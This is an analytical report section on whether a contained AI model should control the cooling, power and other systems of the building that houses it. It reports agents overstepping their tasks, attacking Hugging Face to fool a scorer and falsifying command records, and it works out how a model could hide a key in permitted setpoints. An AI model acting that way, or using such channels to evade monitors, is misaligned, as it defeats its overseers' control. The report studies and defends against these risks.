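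These calculations assume that failures happen by chance. A model that could reach both systems might deliberately disable them together, and a low failure rate for each would not prevent that. The interlock therefore needs to stay off the model's network, as the Triton case suggested.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives five reasons for separating safety systems from ordinary controls. Separation makes it less likely that one fault will affect both, lets engineers change the ordinary controls without disturbing the safety system, and makes the safety system easier to assess. It also improves security and reduces the analysis that engineers need to do.

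A separate interlock needs less analysis, which is especially useful with AI. Engineers can thoroughly test a thermometer, a relay and a breaker, but nobody can check everything a large model might do. If those parts are separate from the model, the interlock's reliability does not depend on anyone understanding the model. Operators can also upgrade the model without reassessing the interlock.

Plants separate safety systems from control systems to varying degrees. The association describes "air-gapped" designs, in which the two have separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. Other plants add a simple data link between the two controllers or connect them through a shared network. In the most integrated designs, one controller does both jobs. The association considers air-gapped designs a legacy concept and says integrated ones are increasingly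 common, although cyber risk rises with integration.

An AI developer has good reason to choose the older design, even if suppliers recommend something more convenient. The interlock could still send its status to the operators through a one-way link. Its settings should be adjustable only by hand, at the device, by someone the model does not advise.

Engineers also need to decide what the safe state is for the whole hall. In Sydney, a safeguard kept the chillers from starting with hot water, which protected them but left the servers without cooling. For a contained model, the natural safe state is to have the servers off and the pumps still running to remove the remaining heat. This is easier than in many industries, such as aviation, because switching off an AI model does not usually endanger anyone.

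A faulty thermometer could trigger an automatic cut-off in a healthy hall and lose days of computing. Engineers commonly reduce this risk by fitting three sensors and triggering the cut-off only when at least two read too high. A temperature cut-off also won't stop a model that misbehaves without overheating the hall, so staff still need a manual switch.

### Stopping the model without losing the cooling

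Operators who depend on a model to run the cooling may hesitate to use its shutdown switch for fear of overheating the hall, and the model could encourage that fear without touching any equipment. Commercial pressure adds to the hesitation. Energy Connects reported that after the CME outage, Citigroup pointed out that data-centre leases can let tenants leave over failures such as cooling problems, and Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne.

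Shutting down a model that controls its own cooling is less likely to overheat the hall if the model's servers produce most of the heat. If they account for 900 kilowatts of a 1-megawatt load, switching them off immediately removes nine tenths of the heat. With no cooling and only the air to absorb heat, the remaining load would warm the hall by 2.5°C a minute instead of 25°C. Stopping the model is much harder if it also cools halls containing other companies' computers, because those computers keep producing heat after the model is shut down. A containment team could avoid this problem by letting the model control cooling only in the hall that houses it.

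Conventional controllers should be ready to take over in either case, as they were in Google's cooling system. They need safe default setpoints that the model cannot edit. The cooling plant also needs spare capacity, because a plant that exactly matches its load cannot return an overheated hall to its normal temperature while the servers are running.

People may still have to step in when the conventional controls fail. In the Netherlands, staff restored water flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual. The Sydney technicians had to know how to restart the chillers by hand and which ones to restart first. Microsoft later concluded that they could have prevented the outage by starting with the chillers carrying the heaviest load. It temporarily increased the night team from three technicians to seven and changed the restart procedure.

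Microsoft also updated the software so that chillers would restart automatically. Michael Hughes, who runs its data centres in the region, argued that software should fix such problems wherever it can. This is sensible for a voltage sag, because software can restart 13 chillers faster than technicians can reach the roofs. But as automation handles more ordinary failures, staff get less practice for the unusual ones it cannot handle.

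There is little direct evidence on how quickly data-centre staff lose manual skills, but they may rarely use those skills in an emergency. If a site has a serious cooling failure every five years and five teams share the shifts equally, each team would deal with one about every 25 years. Many technicians would retire or change jobs without ever restarting the plant in an emergency, and those who had done it might no longer remember how.

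Staff could also forget what normal operation looks like. If a model has chosen every setpoint for three years, few people may know which settings would keep the hall safe without it, or notice when its choices become strange. The written procedures may no longer match the plant, because the model has run it in ways nobody recorded.

Regular drills can counter much of this. Ron Davis of Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that a well-developed drill might have helped the Sydney team or shown that it needed more people. After the failure in the Netherlands, Google Cloud committed one of the affected teams to a monthly emergency drill with the data centre.

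For a contained model, the drill should include switching the model off and running the cooling without it for long enough to reveal problems, perhaps a full day in summer and another in winter. Staff should do this without the model's advice and at times it does not choose. If the hall cannot run for a planned day without the model, the operators do not have an independent shutdown, and they should reduce the model's role until they do.

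## Rules and designs that separate an AI system from its building

Operators who decide to reduce a model's role in running its building will find little official advice on how far to go, because no published standard appears to cover a contained AI system that controls its own facility. The nearest standards deal with AI in industrial equipment, rooms that hold state secrets, theft of AI models by foreign governments, and building controls at American military sites. Together they answer many of the practical questions, but they were mostly written to address dangers from outside the room.

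### Guidance on AI in industrial equipment

The joint guidance published in December 2025 by CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies comes closest to the case of a model running a chiller. It is voluntary and is written for owners of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and door access.

The agencies prefer a "push-based" arrangement, in which the plant sends data to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. In a data hall, the building management system might copy its temperature readings once a minute to a separate buffer for the model to read. Someone who took over the model could not use the buffer to reach the chillers. Where data has to reach a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that staff audit.

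Sending plant readings to an AI system over a one-way link is meant to protect the plant if the system is compromised. The arrangement also suits containment, because the model can receive readings without sending anything. The link would have to be truly one-way, which an ordinary network connection is not.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI control of equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put these through their existing process for approving changes. If it controls equipment, operators can use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in.

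A data hall can overheat within a minute, so this advice suits slow changes, such as a new setpoint for the afternoon, but not the response to a failed pump.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Better models may weaken those reasons. But a containment team also does not yet know the model's goals, which is a reason for caution however skilled the model is.

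Safety decisions are hard to separate from ordinary ones in a data hall, because a warmer setpoint saves energy but leaves less time to react to a failure. Operators could treat the upper temperature limit as a safety decision and the choice of temperature below it as an ordinary one.

Some of the smaller recommendations would also help at a contained site. The agencies want operators to keep conventional automation or manual control ready, and to set thresholds for returning to it. They recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of staff and other machines. Because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, they also suggest asking whether a product can run on site without that connection and whether the operator can turn its AI features off. Otherwise, an owner could buy a chiller for an isolated hall and find that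 it needs to connect to its manufacturer.

Plant measurements can reveal a site's patterns of activity, and the agencies warn that a model trained on them may retain this information. Cutting the data link would not remove that information from the model.

The guidance covers AI that makes mistakes and AI that an attacker has manipulated. It has no advice on a model with aims of its own, or on messages hidden in permitted commands. The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly suit office IT, not industrial equipment.

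### Specifications for secure rooms

American intelligence agencies and their contractors handle their most sensitive material in specially built secure rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2017 and later versions) gives the detailed building rules, which aim to stop leaks through emissions, prevent outsiders from seeing or hearing secrets, and detect intruders.

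These specifications require the owner to complete a checklist recording whether the room contains building management, environmental, lighting or power controls, or backup power supplies. The owner must also identify every outside connection to these systems, including those for remote monitoring or control, and the measures that protect each one. An AI developer could adopt this requirement almost unchanged. Doing so would probably uncover some of the forgotten modems and maintenance links that investigators tend to find only after an attack.

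The specifications prohibit electronic systems with components outside the room's perimeter unless life-safety rules or security require them, or the accrediting official, who certifies the room, approves them. A fire alarm would qualify on safety grounds. A link that let a model inside the room adjust a chiller outside would presumably need the official's approval, since neither life-safety rules nor security require saving energy.

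The rules for audio depend on whether the system can carry sound out of the room. Wiring for safety loudspeakers must enter the room at a single point, with the equipment that electrically isolates it inside the room, close to that point. Owners may install two-way audio only where it is absolutely necessary for safety or security. People in the room must receive an alert when the two-way system is active, so that sound cannot leave without their knowledge.

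Entrance cameras and their cables must stay outside the perimeter, and the cameras must not show classified material or the keypad. Other cables should enter through one opening where possible. The owner must account for what each cable does and remove unused ones, or make them safe if removal isn't feasible.

Other rules allow technicians to maintain telecommunications equipment remotely from another secure room or an adjacent controlled area, over an encrypted link, but not from a manufacturer's office in another city. It would be reasonable to apply the same rule to chillers.

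Most of these rules would work well at an AI site, but they assume trustworthy occupants. A contained model is an untrusted occupant that may have permission to use the building systems. The rules on building systems do not limit how much information an approved connection may carry, so even if a site listed every connection and had an official approve each one, the model could still hide a message in a permitted setpoint.

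Developers also cannot assume that a room sold as compliant meets the rules. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that manufacturers may be wrong when they advertise prefabricated rooms as ready for accreditation without changes. An official has to confirm that each room complies.

Anyone using the specifications needs the current version. The 2017 text was version 1.4, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2020) issued version 1.5 in March 2020. DoD based its 2023 criteria for secure rooms on version 1.5.1 and gave precedence to any newer version.

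Accounts of what changed in 2025 conflict. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the largest update to the standards in 15 years, with more radio shielding and new measures against other emissions. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article published by the Security Industry Association, instead describes a January 2025 memorandum that requires every such room in the United States to meet the existing directive by the end of 2028. The 2017 text already included a checklist for emissions, so at least part of the change may be stricter enforcement of older rules. A developer should get the current text from an accrediting official before starting a design.

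According to the Security Industry Association article, a compliant room costs several times as much as ordinary office space. Stolley and colleagues write that accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, and that altering an old room may cost more than rebuilding it. A private AI developer could follow the rules without seeking accreditation, but it would still have to pay for the construction.

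### A draft standard for AI sites

Thiergart and colleagues adapted the secure-room rules for AI in their March 2026 draft. They want developers to be able to protect models against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, so they focused on measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and specialised hardware.

The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with network access to protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone, while a Black Zone has no network path to them. A Red Zone is a continuous enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, with radio shielding and its own power conditioning. Openings for cooling, power and fire suppression must not leave gaps in the enclosure. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment inside. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and visiting contractors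 must be escorted continuously.

Systems with direct access to the model weights run in a smaller "Weight Enclave" within this network. Hardware enforces the draft's limit on outbound data at the edge of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the exact limit, and they note that the method assumes models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

The draft's definitions seem to imply that cooling equipment outside the Red Zone should have no network link to a model inside it, although the draft contains no such rule. If the model could send setpoints to a chiller over a network, the chiller's controller would apparently have a network path to protected information. The controller would then also need to be in a Red Zone, with shielding and two authorised people present for every repair, which would be impractical for equipment on a roof.

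Temperature readings are easier to accommodate, because sensors inside the Red Zone could supply them without an outside connection. Readings from the rest of the building would count as external data, which operators must hold in a separate staging area and screen before use.

Thiergart and colleagues say that this version has no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning a model whose aims conflict with its developers'. They argue that defences against foreign states overlap substantially with defences against such a model. This is true of shielding, data limits and the ban on microphones, but less so of permissions, because the company may want the model to run the chillers, while a foreign spy has no legitimate reason to.

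The draft also lists among its open questions the isolation of power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share. Developers can choose which secure-room rules to apply, depending on whether they want to prevent only theft or also sabotage and "autonomy threats". A developer that connects a model to its building has good reason to choose the rules that cover all three.

The company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the site, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would give meaningful assurance. Their doubt seems justified for cooling, because the person deciding whether to refuse a link to the chillers would work for the company that stood to save money from it.

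### Rules for data centres and military buildings

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, but has no zone for the cooling plant. It treats AI agents as possible insiders and recommends that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. This recommendation could naturally be extended to any new connection to the building.

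Guo and Tomlinson also describe a component that could give a model more access than its operators intended. Servers contain a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which reports temperature, power draw and fan speed. Administrators also use it to restart the server and change its low-level software. If a team let a model use these controllers just to read temperatures, the model might also gain a way to interfere with its own shutdown. It would be safer to copy the readings to another machine and let the model read them there.

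Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres currently lack their own established security standards and guidelines. The American military has mandatory rules for building controls, but they are not specific to AI. The Department of Defense requires every facility control system in its secure rooms to follow a separate set of cybersecurity criteria, UFC 4-010-06.

*Implementing UFC 4-010-06 Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems* (Weinstein, 2024), a presentation by a Navy facilities official, quotes the UFC criteria as covering all facility control systems that include a network. The Society of American Military Engineers (2023) lists door access, cameras, intrusion detection, fire alarms, fire suppression, public announcements, lighting, electrical systems and cooling among these systems. New designs begun after 7 January 2022 must follow the criteria, according to *Cybersecurity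 Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026), a bulletin from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

For controls that are critical to a site's mission, DoD also sets a minimum rating of "moderate" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The owner of a cooling system would normally care most about availability, meaning whether the system keeps running, but a confidentiality rating makes someone consider what the system's data could reveal. An AI developer could usefully copy this rating and the practice of applying the rules at the design stage. Like the secure building protocols, however, the military criteria do little to protect against harmful commands from authorized users.

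### Five designs, from strictest to loosest

Operators can combine these rules into designs that give a model more or less access to its building. The comparison below is mostly inference, because nobody appears to have tested the designs with a contained model. To give a sense of the costs, suppose a site draws 10 megawatts and uses 15% of that for cooling. Cutting the cooling energy by a fifth would save about 2,600 megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $210,000 at $80 a megawatt-hour.

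The strictest design has no link between the model and the building. The model neither reads from the building nor acts on it, and conventional controllers run the cooling from their own thermometers. This best protects secrets, equipment and staff, and it keeps shutdown independent of the model. The site gives up the $210,000 and may need more spare cooling capacity, because the cooling plant gets no warning of extra heat.

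Isolation with no link between an AI system and its building usually breaks down through small exceptions. An engineer tracing a fault may add a temporary connection and forget it. Staff may describe a cooling problem to the model in a chat window and do what it suggests. Even without a connection, the servers' heat and power draw vary with their work. Regular inspections against a checklist of connections, like the one for secure rooms, would catch a forgotten cable but would not detect staff following the model's suggestions.

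A one-way link sends building readings to the AI system but carries no commands back, so the equipment is as well protected as it would be with no link. The model can use the readings to detect a failing pump or to delay a heavy computing job while the hall is warm. The site has to buy the one-way hardware, and the model cannot request a missing reading.

The model still has to warn staff about the pump, so operators could limit it to choosing from a numbered list of known faults instead of writing free text. The one-way design can also fail if someone exports the whole building database because that is easier than selecting only the temperatures. The model might then receive door records and maintenance notes. A technician might also replace a broken one-way device with an ordinary cable to get the readings back.

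Another option is to run the cooling from a separate, simple controller outside the containment boundary, either conventional automation or a narrow optimiser like Google's. The contained model sends nothing to this controller, although the job scheduler may send it a forecast of the computing load.

This design keeps most of the savings. If a general model could cut cooling energy by a further 2%, not using it would cost the site only about $20,000 a year, less than employing one technician. The owner also has to maintain a second system. Even so, this looks like the best tradeoff for most sites, and it fits the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC to consider established technology before AI.

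The forecast is a weak point because the model may be able to influence which jobs run. A forecast that takes one of ten values every 15 minutes can carry at most about 320 bits a day. A model that fully controlled the forecast could send a 256-bit key in about 19 hours. A false forecast could also cause the controller to make errors, so thermometer readings should always override the forecast.

Operators could undo much of the separation by asking the model to write or tune the controller's program. A few hundred lines of code contain more data than a year of hourly setpoints with five permitted values. The program might also behave differently in conditions nobody had tested. Engineers would need to review it line by line and run it on test equipment before putting it into use.

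A looser design lets the model propose setpoints within fixed bounds. Independent hardware checks each proposal before writing its own command. Suppose the hardware allows five water temperatures, from 16 to 20 °C, and one change an hour of no more than one degree. The model could not shock the plant with a sudden change, and a person could review every proposal, because there would be only 24 a day (eight in a shift) instead of 288.

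Bounded control reduces the savings somewhat because the cooling responds more slowly. Engineers also have to test the hall at the limits, because values that are acceptable alone may be harmful in combination, such as the warmest permitted water with the slowest permitted fans. Five setpoints have only 32 combinations of highest and lowest values, which engineers could test, but 20 setpoints have more than a million. This is a strong reason to give the model control of very few setpoints.

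After a year of good results, operators would be tempted to widen the bounds to allow a larger range or faster changes, but those results would be little evidence of how the model would use the extra freedom. The checker gives no protection if the model can change the checker's settings or falsify the sensor readings it relies on. The model can also encode a short message in permitted values.

Under direct control, the least restrictive design, the model sends commands straight to pumps, valves and chillers. This design could achieve the full savings and needs the least extra hardware. The equipment keeps its built-in protections, and a careful owner would also keep the interlocks. But a mistaken or deliberately harmful command can reach the equipment before anyone reviews it.

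The containment boundary then has to include the plant, its network and the contractors who service them. Securing all of this to Red Zone standards could cost far more than the energy savings. None of the published rules supports direct control by a contained model, and CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution even with AI that nobody is trying to contain.

### Safeguards for each connection

A site can use different designs for different systems. For example, it could send temperature readings to a model through a one-way link, let a separate controller run the chillers, and give neither of them access to the cameras or doors.

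Fire systems are the clearest case where people's safety has to take priority over containment, and the secure-room specifications allow for this with a life-safety exception. The interlocking doors that Thiergart and colleagues require at each entry and exit would also need a manual emergency release.

Remote maintenance is hard to give up because, without it, a fault that a manufacturer could diagnose in minutes might take hours while an engineer travels to the site. The owner would need spare equipment and trained staff on site to cover the delay. If the owner allows remote work, disconnecting the model from the equipment beforehand would at least prevent the maintenance link from becoming a path between the model and the outside.

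The table separates safeguards that published rules support from inferences about what else a contained AI system would need. Most of the rules were written for other purposes.

| Integration | What it puts at risk | Safeguard in published rules | Inference for a contained AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature data | Information about staff presence and how the site runs | One-way transfer out of the plant, with no standing access to it (CISA and ASD’s ACSC) | Use one-way hardware and send only selected readings |
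| Setpoints | Cooling equipment; secrets short enough to hide in commands | Safe operating bounds, human involvement and a fallback to ordinary automation (CISA and ASD’s ACSC) | Allow few values and slow changes, with an independent checker |
| Power | Independent shutdown; information about what the servers are doing | Dedicated power conditioning (Thiergart and colleagues); a list of outside connections to power controls (secure-room specifications) | Give the model no control of breakers or batteries |
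| Cameras | Staff routines, screens and keypads | No cameras in Red Zones (Thiergart and colleagues); entrance cameras outside the perimeter (secure-room specifications) | Give the model no video |
| Microphones | Private conversations, including plans to test or replace the model | No microphones in Red Zones (Thiergart and colleagues); an alert when two-way audio is active (secure-room specifications) | Fit a physical switch that the model cannot operate |
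| Speakers | Staff who might obey a false announcement; secrets that sound could carry | A single entry point for wiring, with electrical isolation (secure-room specifications) | Let only staff and the fire system make announcements |
| Doors | Staff safety; control over who enters | Interlocking doors and two-person access (Thiergart and colleagues); cybersecurity criteria for door controls (DoD) | Keep door controls off the model's network and make exits work by hand |
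| Fire systems | Lives | No safety decisions by language models (CISA and ASD’s ACSC); a life-safety exception for systems that cross the perimeter (secure-room specifications) | Let the fire panel send its status out but accept nothing from the model |
| Remote maintenance | The containment boundary itself | Work from a secure or controlled area over an encrypted link (secure-room specifications, for telecommunications equipment) | Prefer visits to the site, and disconnect the model before any remote work |

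## Does control of the facility defeat containment? The argument premise by premise

Published rules can narrow each connection between a model and its building, but they do not settle whether operators should let a contained model control the building at all. The case against doing so has five premises:

1. Containment is only as strong as its least controlled channel.
2. Control of the facility adds channels that are hard to list and monitor.
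3. A capable model could find and use those channels, and might do so.
4. Safeguards do not fully restore the containment that operators lose by adding them.
5. Operators can get the benefits without giving control to the contained system.

If all five premises are true, operators should not give the contained system control of its facility. The first four describe a risk, and the fifth is that operators can avoid it while giving up little. The conclusion therefore depends on weighing the risk against the benefits, and it could change if a general model turned out to save much more energy than a separate controller. The argument also applies only to control. It gives little reason to withhold temperature readings from a model that receives them through a one-way link, because the link gives the model no outgoing channel.

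### Containment is only as strong as its least controlled channel

Taken literally, this premise counts against the argument, because if only the weakest channel matters, adding a more secure one does not weaken containment. For example, if a site already checks software updates poorly, adding a link to the chillers that carries 56 bits a day would leave containment as weak as before.

That would be correct if a model always knew the easiest way out and took it, but a model has to search and may find a harder route first. Suppose the update route has a 5% chance of failing in a year and the chiller link has an independent 2% chance. The chance that at least one fails is then 6.9%. Twenty independent channels with a 0.5% chance each would have almost a 10% chance of at least one failure, even though none of them looks weak. Containment is therefore at best as strong as its least controlled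 channel, and each further channel weakens it a little.

Which channel is weakest also depends on the harm. If the operators fear losing a terabyte of weights, the update route is the main concern, because sending that much data through even a large set of setpoints would take thousands of years. For a short encryption key, the two routes may be equally bad. If they fear that the model will stop the pumps, the cooling link may be the only route, and a perfect network boundary elsewhere would not help.

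### Control adds channels that are hard to list and monitor

A setpoint seems a poor example of a channel that is hard to list. It is one number, written at known times to a known device, so an engineer can calculate the most information it could carry. Few software connections are so easy to describe, and an operator could fairly call a chiller link with five permitted values the best understood channel on the site.

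This objection holds when the setpoint goes over a fixed link to one controller that has no other connections. More commonly, the setpoint passes through a shared building management system, and the objection fails because the operators would have to trace everywhere the setpoint goes.

AI agents can turn an ordinary shared service into a communication channel. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber test with tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. The agents had built it inside a shared internal service that they needed for their work. METR understood that this service had not been designed to stop its users from communicating.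 A building management system is also a shared service, and it is designed to let devices read each other's values.

A known channel can still be hard to monitor. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. METR had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as "often-unreliable", and its data still missed a small part of the activity. A cooling link that carries 288 commands a day would be far easier to record. Interpreting the record would be harder, because a message encoded as 18 °C would look like an ordinary temperature, unlike an agent's written request for help.

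### What current models can do

To get past its boundary through these channels, a model would need both the skill to find a way and a tendency to look for one, and it might have either without the other.

AI systems have quickly become better at breaking into computer networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, covers a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders designed it to resist likely threats, had the design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to hold for much longer.

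GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed about 43 hours and $429. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence, but the sample is small enough that the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 78%.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

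- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- Some of the Windows protections were off, and the software dated from before September 2026.
- The goal was narrow: administrative control of one part of the network.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

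Some of these conditions matter less for a contained model than for an ordinary company. A developer studying a model inside a secure site may also switch off its misuse safeguards, for the same reason AISI did. Zorz reports that the simulated network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a business but roughly what an isolated AI site would have. The absence of defenders matters more, because a containment team should be watching.

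AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

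Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports less alarming results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both sets of results can be right, because the evaluators chose different targets and Zero Energy had no active defenders. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. If that pattern holds elsewhere, monitoring a model may remain useful for longer than containment that depends on flawless software.

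Zero Energy imitates an office network, so it offers only indirect evidence about chillers and pumps. UK AISI's industrial-control test, Cooling Tower, offers more direct evidence. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the most recent models it covered, released up to February 2026, completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the test's seven steps. Claude Mythos Preview failed the test in April, but AISI explained that this was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

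The three successes in ten attempts that followed in May are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, nobody defended the network, and the model began with access to it. That access makes the result weaker evidence about outside hackers but stronger evidence about a contained model, whose operators would have given it access themselves.

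Booz Allen, an American government contractor that sells security services, ran a seemingly harder trial in a laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, working on systems they had not seen before and adapting when blocked. In one case, a model went from a compromised device at the network's edge to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

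An operator whose own model is weaker than these could take only short-lived reassurance from that. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. An operator who relied on a model's lack of skill would have to retest it several times a year.

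None of these tests put a contained model in charge of its own building, but they measured the skills a model would need to get from a chiller link to the rest of a building management system, such as exploring an unfamiliar network and recognising what a device does. The evidence that a model could do this is strong. There is no comparable evidence that a model could send a message through heat, sound or light without help, so this part of the premise remains a guess.

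### What current models are inclined to do

The Hugging Face incident is the largest case of AI agents knowingly going beyond their task. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned work. They apparently attacked it mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

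The rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but they were 58% of those that used the board. The low figure is weak evidence of restraint, because agents that never found the board had no chance to join the attack. The high figure overstates agents' general tendency to misbehave, because they usually went looking for a way to cheat after OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task.

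The agents' aims were narrower than the scale of the attack suggests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not assess its safeguards. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

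AISI's July incident, in which an agent used fake accounts to push malicious code, comes from a smaller set of runs. AISI reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, or about one in five of the 43 runs that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its task in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total overstates how many times a model independently decided to act outside its task.

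No agent in the AISI test tried to break out of the sandbox. They already had internet access, so they had little need to. The institute also could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

A similar confusion affected Claude in a security exercise at Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that the instructions said there was no internet access and set no limits on what the model could access. But the model reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. A model in a data hall might mistake a working pump for a simulated one if its instructions described its environment incorrectly.

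Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in AISI's test, one run in 35, would be high for a system that acts all day. A model that overstepped at that rate would have about a 94% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent tasks. The test was hard and the agents had open internet access, so a model doing ordinary cooling work should overstep less often. But a model that adjusts the cooling every five minutes would act about 105,000 times a year, and operators would not know how many of those occasions resembled the test.

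The best objection to this evidence is that the agents were doing cyber tasks and went too far in trying to complete them. No one has shown a model trying to escape for its own sake, and a model told to keep a data hall cool has no flag to capture or scorer to fool. This is a good reason to expect fewer problems from a model running the cooling than from a hacking agent.

Cooling tasks can also be impossible. Suppose managers tell a model to cut energy use by 30% in a plant that wastes only 10%. The model could report that it cannot do this, or it could change what the energy meter records, much as OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer. Operators can reduce this risk by setting achievable targets and treating a report of failure as an acceptable result. After its own incident, AISI added checks that a task can be solved by the intended route.

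The premise requires only that a model *might* use a channel. Recent models meet this condition, but the rates at which they use such channels differ so much that an operator cannot apply one model's rate to another.

### Safeguards do not fully restore what was lost

The word "fully" makes this premise easy to defend, but also not very informative, since operators already accept imperfect safeguards for staff, deliveries and software updates. The useful comparison is still between the site with the link and the same site without it.

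Good safeguards against equipment damage come close to restoring the protection that was lost. A hard-wired interlock works whether or not anyone notices what the model is doing, and limiting the model to a small set of tested setpoints leaves it few harmful commands to give. A careful operator could reasonably reject the premise for this kind of harm.

Safeguards that depend on noticing misbehaviour have a worse record. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the platform. At AISI, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up an unusual transfer of data. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and it is now adding some.

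A three-day delay in detection matters more when the link can carry more data. A model that could choose among 100 temperatures every five minutes could send a 256-bit key in about three hours. With five temperatures and one change an hour, it could send at most 168 bits of it in three days. A narrow channel therefore gives a slow monitor more time to detect the leak, but the monitor still has to recognise that something is wrong, and a permitted temperature is very little evidence of that.

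Records also need protection. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small trials that were easy to spot, and the investigators did not see agents succeed in altering the original logs, which were out of their reach. This supports keeping a facility's command records on equipment that the model cannot reach.

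AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This is a reason not to rely on the model's good behaviour to cover whatever the other safeguards miss, as some operators might. Better behaviour is still worth having because it leaves the safeguards fewer attempts to stop, but it is a poor reason to add a channel.

### The benefits do not require the contained system

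Every large measured saving from AI cooling has come from narrow software, which can run on a separate machine. This premise is the best supported for an ordinary site today, but it has three weak points.

The first is scale, because an extra 2% off the cooling bill would be worth only about $20,000 a year at a 10-megawatt site but about $2 million at a 1-gigawatt campus, which is enough to be a financial incentive. A developer could still confine the model to one building and let separate controllers run the campus. It would lose the extra saving only if a general model were better at controlling the cooling and nobody could build what it had learned into a simpler controller.

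Research is a harder case. A developer may want to know whether its model can be trusted to run equipment, and testing a separate optimiser would not answer that. The contained model must be given control of something, but it does not have to be the building that contains it. The developer could use a simulated plant or a test rig with its own pumps and no connection to the hall, as Booz Allen did with its isolated laboratory. If the model behaved badly, it would damage the rig instead of the cooling for its own servers.

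The argument's last weak point is an emergency in which conventional controls fail in a way that only the model could diagnose, so giving it control might save the hall. A site with a working shutdown does not face this choice, because it can switch the servers off and repair the plant without rushing. The company would lose some computing time, but that is much less serious than having to decide in an emergency what the model may control.

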